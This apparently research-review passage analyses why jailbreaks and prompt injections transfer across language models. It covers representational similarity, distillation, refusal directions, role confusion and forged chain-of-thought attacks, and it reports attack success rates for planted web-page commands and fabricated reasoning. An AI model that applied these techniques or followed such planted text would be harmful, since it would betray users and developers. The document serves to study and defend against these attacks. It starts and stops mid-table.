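| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about soup | Poem about soup |
| Poem about soup | Poem about rain | Soup recipe |

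The models share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. They differ only on the poem about soup, which model A places with the other poem and model B places with the other text about soup.

On this scale, a similarity of 0.5 means that two models agree on two thirds of their links. Angell and colleagues rarely found similarities above 0.5. Unrelated representations would agree on about 1% of their links, according to a formula derived in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

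However, the measure may miss fine distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared image models with text models and found that the measure captures only coarse structure, such as broad categories, when the neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, as they do here. Two models of the same kind still agreed in finer comparisons, so the objection may be weaker for two language models.

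### Similar models share jailbreaks, and so do some dissimilar ones

Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pair of models, they calculated the score with each model as the source and averaged the two results.

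A jailbreak's strength predicted its success better when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair had a low score. But some dissimilar pairs also had high scores. Similarity therefore seems to be enough for jailbreaks to carry over between these models, but it isn't necessary. Some jailbreaks probably work better than others on almost any model, as the lopsided transfer in TRAP and the Arena also suggests.

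The evidence is weaker than the paper's figure of 380 pairs suggests. Both measures are the same in either direction, so there are only 190 distinct pairs, from 20 models. The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 pairs. In four of those pairs, both models come from the same family. Models in the same family also share other things, such as their training recipe, that could give them similar weaknesses. Angell and colleagues also chose the depth at which to measure similarity because it predicted transfer best, which favours their hypothesis.

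### Making one model more like another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation to change how similar two models' internal representations were. Distillation trains one model (the student) on another's (the teacher's) answers. They had a teacher answer 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a student from a different model family to imitate the answers. They also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that the training wouldn't weaken its safeguards. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

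In one of three pairs of models, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, so the share of links on which the two models agreed rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. This happened in all three pairs and at every threshold Angell and colleagues tried for what counts as strong. They also tuned new suffixes on the student before and after the training, and those tuned after it always transferred better to the teacher.

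This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of 20 models. The teacher didn't change, so it can't have become easier to fool. And because the student saw only harmless answers, it can't have copied the teacher's weaknesses from examples of them. Something the student learned from those answers must have made its weaknesses a better guide to the teacher's.

The cause of the transfer need not be similar internal representations. A student that imitates a teacher's answers also behaves more like the teacher, and the argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* implies that similar behaviour alone could make text attacks transfer. Representational similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer didn't closely follow that curve, so the timing doesn't clearly point to representations either.

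The training may also have changed which jailbreaks were counted, because Angell and colleagues measured transfer only for those above a threshold of strength on the student. If practice at refusing made the student harder to fool, the jailbreaks that still beat it would be more effective and would probably work better on any target. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help check this. If jailbreaks then transferred just as well to the original teacher, similarity would not be the reason.

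Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a "fundamental flaw in contextual representations", and not merely gaps in safety training. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that similar representations can explain why two models fail on the same attacks. Similarity can't explain why either model fails in the first place, because two models that encode text alike will also resist the same attacks if the encoding is good.

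### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the specific part of the representation that an attack changes. They studied gibberish suffixes using a model's "refusal direction", which is the average of the model's representations of harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to the representation of a harmless request makes the model refuse, and subtracting it from the representation of a harmful one makes refusal less likely.

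Researchers tuned 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. In most models, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal representation away from refusal. With the other features at their average values, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by 3 to 37, depending on the model. Whether two requests had similar meanings explained less than 5% of the variation.

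Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. For suffixes tuned on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen 2.5, a larger push was again associated with success, with the odds about 4 times as high. In the other direction, too few suffixes worked to show any pattern. The researchers also changed the tuning procedure to reward a larger push. The best of six settings raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, but the two highest settings lowered it.

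The two models each separate harmful from harmless requests in their own way, but the same text can sometimes blur that separation in both. This makes the idea of shared representations more specific, though one pair of models is not enough to show that the effect is common.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

If models encode text alike, they should also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the excess agreement probably occurs because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

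On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added only 2 percentage points to the agreement between two models, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On the second, a shared developer and a shared base architecture each added about 7 points, and accuracy added less.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Their measure builds on error consistency but also takes into account which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is.

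In a preliminary search for causes, Goel and colleagues found that the questions' difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the suggestion of Dziemian and colleagues that such training causes the transfer in the Arena. The pattern also seemed to hold for Mamba models, which process text differently from the transformers that most developers use. If so, a particular architecture is unlikely to be the cause of the shared mistakes.

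Different models' errors are also correlated in their internal representations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters judge whether claims were true. They compared the models' written verdicts with verdicts that simple classifiers produced from the models' internal representations. The classifiers were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated across models (0.28, against 0.25 for the written verdicts).

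Gorbett and colleagues also show how much this correlation matters. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

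The formula also applies to hostile pages. Suppose two models each fall for 30% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 9% of attacks would fool both. With a correlation of 0.36, 16.6% would, and with 0.26, 14.5% would. Halving each model's failure rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share to 6.8%. In the voting defence that Shapira and colleagues proposed, a voter from another company therefore helps somewhat, but a voter that is harder to fool may help much more.

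### Where the similarity comes from

The obvious source is shared web text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of one billion parameters each. They ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, three separate times on each of 25 collections of text. They then gave two copies of each pretrained model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on every model and correlated these success rates between models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers to each prompt.

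| What two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run, training text and safety training | 0.984 |
| Training text and safety training | 0.811 |
| Safety training only | 0.779 |

Sharing the training text made little difference to which jailbreaks worked, while sharing the pretraining run mattered about five times as much. Even repeating a run from the same random starting point gave a correlation of only 0.844. The training text did, however, account for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed overall.

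This counts against the prediction that weaknesses follow the training data, but not decisively. All 25 collections may contain the same fragile patterns, since they are all large bodies of typical pretraining text. The correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different text is also high, but these models had the same architecture and safety training, and some jailbreaks work better than others on any model.

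Chang and colleagues could remove the effect of generally strong jailbreaks for 1,212 of the prompts, which combined 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. They subtracted how well each template worked overall and how hard each request was to refuse. The gap between models from the same run and models from different runs on the same text then grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Much of the vulnerability that separately trained models share therefore seems to be to generally strong templates and requests that are hard to refuse. Which combinations of template and request work depends far more on the individual run.

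Many models share a pretraining run because developers often fine-tune someone else's open model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a base model's representations predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak will also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Shared pretraining can explain why models fine-tuned from the same Llama model share weaknesses, but it can't explain weaknesses shared by GPT-5 and Claude unless they were also built from a common model.

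Training on other models' outputs could make models from different companies similar even if they share no base model. In the distillation experiment, training on 52,000 ordinary answers was enough to make two models noticeably more alike, but the experiment didn't measure how often developers train on a competitor's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement that close suggests some common origin.

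The remaining possibility is that models converge as they grow, whatever their data. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "Platonic representation hypothesis", arguing that large networks converge because they all model the same world. Gröger and colleagues found that part of the evidence was an artefact of how similarity was measured. Larger models can score as more similar because their representations contain more numbers, and because researchers search more layers for the best match. After correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items lie close together remained. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend towards closer agreement between language and image models levels off in recent language models. Both studies deal mainly with agreement between images and text, so they don't establish how far two language models converge.

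### From jailbreaks to hostile pages

All the transfer experiments in this section used jailbreaks, and the refusal direction shows why their results may not apply to hostile web pages. A jailbreak suffix works by making a harmful request look less harmful to the model. A web page's request to open a link already looks harmless, so there is usually no refusal to overcome. Two models could classify exactly the same requests as harmful and still differ in how they track who wrote each part of the text.

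The similarity measure doesn't cover this ability either. Angell and colleagues computed it from short, harmless instructions typed by a user, with no web page in the prompt. A high score shows that two models group such instructions alike, but it may be weak evidence of how they treat an instruction inside a product review.

Commercial models may also differ from open ones in their representations. *JailBound* (2026) tuned jailbreaks on Qwen 2.5 14B and tried them on many other models. They transferred least to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Gemini fell between those and the open models. Different representations or better safeguards could explain this equally well, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Even among the open models, belonging to the same family didn't predict transfer well. The jailbreaks worked 38% of the time on the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, but 50% of the time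 on Llama 3.2 1B and 41% on Llama 3.1 8B.

A direct test would check whether open models that represent hostile pages more similarly also have more strongly correlated failures on those pages. Researchers could then use distillation to make two agents more alike and see whether they fall for more of the same pages. Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the pair with the most strongly correlated failures in TRAP, because their developers don't release the models' internal representations.

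## Confusing instructions with page content

The second candidate for claim 3 might explain why a model fails in the first place, which similar representations can't. Every current language model receives commands and data in one stream of text, and according to this explanation, none reliably tells them apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) makes the most detailed case for it.

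### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Developers divide the stream into segments, which they call roles. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds the user's messages, and the tool role holds whatever the agent fetches, including web pages. The model's own text has two more roles, one for its reasoning and one for its replies. Special tokens called role tags mark where each segment begins and ends.

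The provider's software inserts these tags and normally turns any imitation of them into ordinary characters, so an attacker can't tag text as user text, even if it sounds like something a user would write.

The instruction hierarchy is the order of authority that developers train a model to give these roles. It determines which instruction should prevail when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from whether a model can follow an instruction at all. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) ranks the system first, then the user, then earlier conversation, then tools. A prompt injection on a web page succeeds when the model follows text from the bottom of this order over a request from higher up.

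Knowing a text's role isn't always enough to decide what to do with it. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which someone asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to reply to the emails, it has to treat the question as a request and check it against the developer's rules about sharing project details.

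### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

Suppose a web page contains a command to send a file of passwords to a stranger, and the agent ignores it. Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. The model may have recognised that the command came from a page, which has no authority to give orders. They call this role perception. Or it may have recognised a request for passwords as an attack familiar from its training, which they call attack memorisation.

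Only role perception should carry over to unfamiliar attacks. A model that identifies a sentence as page content can ignore instructions in it, however the attacker words them. If a model has only learned which requests look suspicious, it has no basis for refusing a malicious request that looks ordinary, and it may also refuse a real user who has a good reason to upload a file.

Memorising attacks and perceiving roles correctly both produce the same refusal, so a model's behaviour on one attack can't show which it relied on. Ye and colleagues infer that current defences rely on memorisation because late-2025 models scored almost perfectly on fixed lists of attacks, while people who kept revising their attacks beat them nearly every time. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a persistent attacker would also eventually beat a model that perceived roles correctly most of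 the time.

### Measuring which role a model assigns

To measure role perception more directly, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's internal representation of it. Their probes predicted the role of each token. They trained them on 250 passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage inside the tags of each of the five roles in turn. Because the words were identical across roles, the probes could learn only what the tags do to the representation. In real conversations, user messages both carry user tags and sound like a user, so the probes could have learned either.

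For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the user role's probability "Userness" and the reasoning role's probability "CoTness", after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning.

They first tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with all the tags removed. When they tagged the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning's CoTness was again 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

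They then took users' messages from 200 conversations and tagged them first as user text and then as tool output, as if the messages had come from a web page.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Probability of tool role with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (Nvidia) | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
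| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

In all four models, the probe classified text that sounded like a user as user text, whatever its tag. Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If tags determined how a model represents text, Userness with tool tags would be close to zero.

This shows that style and tags affect the same part of the representation, and that style affects it more, though the tag may still affect other parts. A real web page may cause less confusion than this test because other material surrounds the command. In 100 simulated attacks through web pages, the planted request averaged 51% for Userness and 33% for the tool role.

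### Why forged reasoning works

Models normally act on the conclusions in their own reasoning without examining them again. Ye and colleagues exploited this by adding fabricated text that imitated the target model's reasoning and ended with the conclusion that the attacker's request was acceptable.

Six OpenAI models received 313 harmful requests from a user. Without forged reasoning, the models complied at most 4% of the time. With it, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and 17 to 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a private file. The command alone worked 0 to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70%, even though the user's request warned the agent about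 malicious commands in the page.

Two variations on the first test separate the effect of the argument from the effect of its style. In one, the forged text gave absurd reasons for complying, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. These worked about as well as plausible reasons, with success rates of 60% and 63%. In the other, a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

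On gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues also changed one aspect of the style at a time. Rewriting fragmentary sentences as standard prose reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing a two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning reduced it to 42%. Both changes lowered CoTness, and the change in sentence structure lowered both CoTness and the success rate more.

### Whether confusion causes success

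If role confusion explains these results, the probe should predict which attacks will succeed. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of 626 forgeries, half in the reasoning style and half rewritten. The attacks' success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Much of this rise may reflect the difference between the two halves. In an online discussion, Ye, posting as charlescye, accepted that CoTness was a poor predictor among forgeries of the same style, and that rewriting changes many things at once.

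Ye and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on ordinary prompt injection. They wrote one fixed command to upload a private file and 212 wrappers to put around it. Some wrappers labeled the command as coming from the user, some labeled it as coming from a tool, and others imitated the formats of various chat systems or gave no sign of a role. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, each with a randomly chosen wrapper and web page. The command succeeded in 2% of the attempts where its Userness was lowest and 70% of those where it was highest. Userness still predicted success among wrappers that used the same role label, and a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

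charlescye compares this design to an instrumental-variable study in economics. Researchers who can't control a suspected cause vary something that influences it, then see whether the outcome changes. Here the wrapper influences how much the command looks like user text, while the command itself stays the same.

The argument assumes that the wrapper affects success only through role confusion. The paper's regression leaves some doubt about this, because at equal Userness, wrappers that attributed the command to the user still had about 4.4 times the odds of success of those that attributed it to a tool. The probe may measure confusion imprecisely, or the wrappers may also affect success in another way. For example, the model may read a command formatted as a record of a tool call as something that has already happened.

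Editing the representation itself would be a more direct test. charlescye reports that such edits looked promising at first but were not robust. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, had more success with a direction that separates commands the user has authorised from commands that are only data. Editing Qwen 2.5 7B's representation along this direction reduced the attack success rate in controlled tasks from 46% to 26% without harming performance on ordinary tasks. The effect on a smaller Qwen model was too small to distinguish from chance.

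Their direction may carry information about more than roles. In another experiment, they took two user requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, and swapped their positions along the direction. In the later layers, this changed which tool the model chose in 82 to 98% of cases. Both requests were authorised instructions, so their positions should have been nearly the same if the direction measured only role.

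### Which models the evidence covers

Ye and colleagues probed the internals of four open models from three developers. They also attacked o4-mini, three versions of GPT-5, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2, but did not probe them. The rise from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. They did not test Claude or Gemini.

Models from several families therefore confuse user text with tool output, but the evidence linking this confusion to attack success is much narrower. The result for reasoning text may be narrower still. In a longer write-up, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), Ye and colleagues say every model they examined clearly separated user text from replies, but fewer had a clearly separable reasoning role. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good in this respect.

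In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at a security company, extended the evidence to newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4. They measured how strongly planted text resembled the system role and used this to tell attacks from harmless text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma. Role confusion was associated with success on both models, though only slightly on Gemma. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's request identified successful attacks better, scoring 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

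Role confusion could also explain why some attacks carry over between companies' models. Forged reasoning worked on GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 in 74 to 92% of attempts. Ye and colleagues noticed that several model families reason in similar styles, so one set of examples was enough to imitate most of them. This explanation also fits the success of fake administrator labels in *Mind the Web*, and of invented reasoning and fake message markers in the Arena.

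However, testing role confusion as a common cause would require comparing ordinary models with designs that separate instructions from data.

### A misattributed argument or a bad one

Claim 4 is that the common cause is a limit of reasoning. The two variations on forged reasoning count against a simple version of this claim. Absurd reasons were not much less effective than plausible ones, while rewording the argument made a substantial difference. If the models had been weighing the argument, the results should have been the reverse. The models seem to have misjudged who wrote the text, treating it as a conclusion they had already reached.

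One reply is that noticing an implausible source is itself reasoning. Someone who read in their own diary that a green shirt makes a dangerous request safe would probably doubt that they had written it. The models had similar clues, since the reason was absurd and the text appeared in the user's message. In the web-page test, they also had a warning. They failed to infer from these clues that the text was forged.

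According to Ye and colleagues, the best closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning by detecting that its style differs from their own. This supports the reply, because a better inference about the source seems to have prevented the failure. Ye and colleagues consider it a poor solution, since the model still identifies the source by style and has to treat its real reasoning as suspect too. A model that read the tags reliably wouldn't need to infer the source.

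Both sides can be right about different stages. The models first ignore a reliable label, and that isn't a failure to weigh an argument. They then miss the other signs that something is wrong, which looks more like a failure of reasoning.

### How well models follow the hierarchy

In behavioural studies, models often apply the instruction hierarchy badly, but they differ widely. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in a structured data format and to answer in plain prose. Every model obeyed at least 94% of the time when it received only one instruction from a pair. When one instruction was in the system role and the other came from the user, the models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of cases.

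To isolate the effect of the role, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 points more often when it came from the system than when it came from the user, and gpt-oss-20b did so 20 points more often. Two Llama models and Qwen 2.5 7B followed it 15 to 29 points less often when it came from the system. The tags evidently do influence some models, including the one on which Ye and colleagues' main result depends. However, this comparison involves the system and user roles. A model could distinguish those well and still confuse user text with a web page.

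Conflicts that involve tools or other context can be harder. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B handled 4% of conflicts in tool-use tasks correctly when it answered immediately and 27% when it reasoned first. Training on examples of the instruction hierarchy raised this to 39%, compared with 84% on tasks without a conflict. The training examples contained no tool text, so some of what the model learned about the system and user roles seems to have carried over to tools. The considerable gain from reasoning is hard to explain if the model had no usable information about the source of the text.

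Small models can fail almost completely. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested them on identifying the language of a text. When the context contained a contradictory instruction, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 4.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 100% to 0.6%.

Models that grade other models' answers have a similar problem. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), they tend to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over answers that follow the system's, and most did worse than random guessing on questions where the two often conflicted. Training a model with such a grader could teach it to wrongly rank the user's instructions above the system's.

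### Evidence that models know more than they act on

Several studies suggest that models often have the information they need but don't act on it. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models user messages that asked them either to carry out a command or to summarise a note containing it. A probe could tell the two kinds of message apart with a score of 0.92, even when quotation marks were a misleading cue. In Qwen, it could do so at earlier layers than those where editing the representation had much effect on the model's choice.

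This is consistent with the tests that used mismatched tags. All the text in Yu and colleagues' messages came from the user, and the words around the command showed how the model should treat it. A model can use such cues correctly and still give too little weight to a tag.

Dong, Liu and colleagues present a stronger challenge in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted command. On eight open models, including the very large Kimi K3, the probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on kinds of attack and task absent from their training data. According to Gupta and Tembey, Dong and colleagues also examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected an attack on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

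Dong and colleagues then had their software begin the model's reasoning with a short warning whenever the probe detected an attack. The success rate of attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Such large drops would be unlikely if the models had no way of telling a planted command from the user's request.

But detecting an attack is different from perceiving its role. The probes also worked on two models that developers had not yet taught about roles, so the probes may be responding to wording typical of attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that probes for truth and deception have also turned out to track things that merely accompany truth or deception.

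Gupta and Tembey's comparison may reconcile the two sets of findings. In both models they tested, a probe trained to detect planted instructions identified failed attacks better than successful ones, while the measure of role confusion identified successful attacks better. A model may be more likely to resist an attack that stands out internally and to obey one that resembles text from a trusted role.

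Other failures occur after the model has sorted out the roles. Kariyappa and Suh read the reasoning of three models that had broken the hierarchy. In the failures on safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had usually reached the right decision but then written an answer that violated it, while Qwen3.6 had usually prioritized the wrong instruction. In a simpler test, Gemma 4 was told to answer only in English and was later asked for French. The share of correct answers fell from 62% when one exchange separated the two instructions to zero when eight did. When asked directly, the model could still spot the conflict almost every time.

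Role confusion also can't explain attacks that contain no command, such as the fabricated sources in the SearchGEO test, which succeeded far more often than hidden commands did. A model can recognise such sources as web pages and still treat their claims as true.

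## What counts as a failure of reasoning

Claim 4 is that the models' common weakness is a limit of reasoning. An attacker can get an agent to obey a stranger, believe a lie or abandon its task even when the agent's reasoning is sound. Testing the claim requires a definition that separates bad reasoning from bad information.

One approach is to compare the agent with a careful reasoner who has the same text, tools and task. If the careful reasoner would have avoided the agent's mistake, the agent's reasoning failed. Otherwise, the agent only lacked information.

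At least four different failures can lie behind a successful attack:

- Misattribution: the agent misjudges who wrote something, for example by treating a stranger's comment as the user's instruction.
- False premise: the agent reasons soundly from something untrue. It buys the £100 ticket because it believes the seller's promise of a refund.
- Wrong inference: the evidence is true, but the agent draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.
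- Lost goal: the agent understands what it reads but stops pursuing what the user asked for.

A wrong inference is always a failure of reasoning. An agent that loses its goal also fails the comparison, although the cause may be poor memory or attention. Misattribution and false premises count as failures of reasoning only if the agent had some way of noticing the problem.

### A forged letter and a page that has moved

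Suppose an accountant receives a perfectly forged letter from the company's director ordering a payment, and pays it. The accountant has misattributed the letter but made no error in reasoning. If the forger had misspelled the director's name, the accountant would have overlooked a clue, and the reasoning would be at fault. Role confusion is harder to classify because role tags are a clue that no forger can imitate, but a model may never have learned to rely on them.

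Suppose two websites display the same notice that the page has moved, with a link to a new address. One notice is honest and the other leads to an attacker's site. If nothing else distinguishes the two sites, an agent has to treat them alike, and whatever it does will be wrong on one of them.

Whether it should follow the link depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of such notices that are honest, b the benefit of following an honest one, and c the cost of following a dishonest one. Following the link is worthwhile on average if

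p × b > (1 − p) × c.

If 99% of notices are honest, with a benefit of 1 from following an honest one and a harm of 10 from following a false one, the expected benefit is 0.99 and the expected harm is 0.1. The agent should therefore follow the link. If the new page then asks for a password whose theft would do a harm of 1,000, the expected harm rises to 10 and the agent should stop. Opening the page was reasonable even if the notice was false. So a benchmark that counts a click as a successful attack, as TRAP does, can't show by itself that the agent reasoned badly.

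In *Mind the Web*, a visitor claimed in a comment that a better version existed elsewhere. A careful reader would have wondered why the site's owner hadn't announced the move. The agents could have noticed the same clue, which supports Shapira and colleagues' view that the agents' contextual reasoning failed. But the agents may also have overlooked that a visitor wrote the comment, so the experiment can't show whether they misattributed the claim or accepted a false premise.

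### One false article among thousands

Accepting a false premise is a failure of reasoning if the agent could easily have found out the truth. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people, laws and companies were fictional, so models couldn't already know the answers. Shah and Ozgur also removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587.

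Each agent could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. In the attack condition, the software placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available. Each model answered every question ten times in both conditions.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
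| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and said the lower figure came from an early draft. GPT-4o read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure.

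GPT-4o accepted a false premise that another search would have exposed, while GPT-5 had the contrary evidence and weighed it badly. A careful reasoner would have done better than either, especially if told to cross-check sources, as both models were. GPT-5 searched about as much with the false article as without it, averaging 6.6 and 6.5 tool calls respectively. Shah and Ozgur don't report how many failures were of each type.

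As a check that the questions were answerable, people attempted 50 of them with the same search tools. They scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Each question went to an annotator in both conditions, so some annotators may have remembered an answer from the first time, but the models' failures are too large to be explained by unanswerable questions.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models trust the top search result too much, but they tested only that position. Chen and colleagues compared fabricated results at the top, middle and bottom of the list, using Gemini 3 Flash, and found no significant difference. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* also reports that rank had little influence on research agents. The false article may have succeeded because a language model wrote it to fit the question and explain away the correct answer.

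*Is Deep Research Reliable?* offers another sign that agents fail to use what models can work out. It includes 5,933 pieces of misleading material, each kept only after several models consistently classified it as misleading. Research agents could still adopt the material's false conclusions in their reports. The tests covered three language models in two open-source frameworks, plus one closed system.

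Accepting fabricated evidence is less clearly a failure of reasoning when the evidence is convincing. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 initially recognised 95% of the hardest false claims as false. That share fell to 39% after one round of refinements to the fabricated evidence for those claims, and to 25% after five rounds. A person might also change their mind if the evidence looked strong enough, so these figures alone don't show a flaw in GPT-5's reasoning.

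All six models in the table are OpenAI's, so the results can't show that language models in general have what Shah and Ozgur call "fundamental limitations in retrieval-based reasoning."

### One true sentence that overturns an answer

A test of wrong inference must not contain false statements. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) left the original evidence intact and added one sentence meant to follow from it. A careful reasoner should not change the answer, because the sentence adds no new information.

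Hu and colleagues used two tasks with 1,000 cases each. In the medical task, a model read the abstract of a study and answered a research question with yes, no or maybe. In the code task, it decided whether a piece of software was vulnerable, and exactly half of the cases were vulnerable. The attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, identified the inferences that supported the correct answer and chose an important one that seemed open to doubt. It then wrote up to ten true sentences that qualified this inference without stating a conclusion. Hu and colleagues call this a one-relation attack because it targets a single link between evidence and conclusion.

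In one code case, a program copied log entries into a web page without making them safe, so an attacker could insert code into the page. The added note was a true statement that the program didn't write past the end of its memory buffer. Writing past the buffer is a different kind of flaw, and its absence doesn't fix the first one. Luna judged the program vulnerable with 93% confidence before the note was added, and safe with 98% confidence afterward.

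The first test covered 18 models, eight from OpenAI and ten open. An attack succeeded if any of the ten sentences, tried one at a time, overturned an initially correct answer. Averaged over the two tasks, the success rate was 54.9% for OpenAI's models and 80.0% for the open ones. In a second test, the attacker chose one sentence without seeing any model's response and used it on every model. The table shows six of the ten models in that test.

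| Model | Medical: initially correct | Best of ten | One blind attempt | Code: initially correct | Best of ten | One blind attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 77.7% | 47.6% | 26.8% | 69.2% | 42.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 73.5% | 59.6% | 36.6% | 70.7% | 57.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 68.4% | 43.0% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0% | 48.7% | 28.3% | 58.0% | 97.2% | 83.1% |
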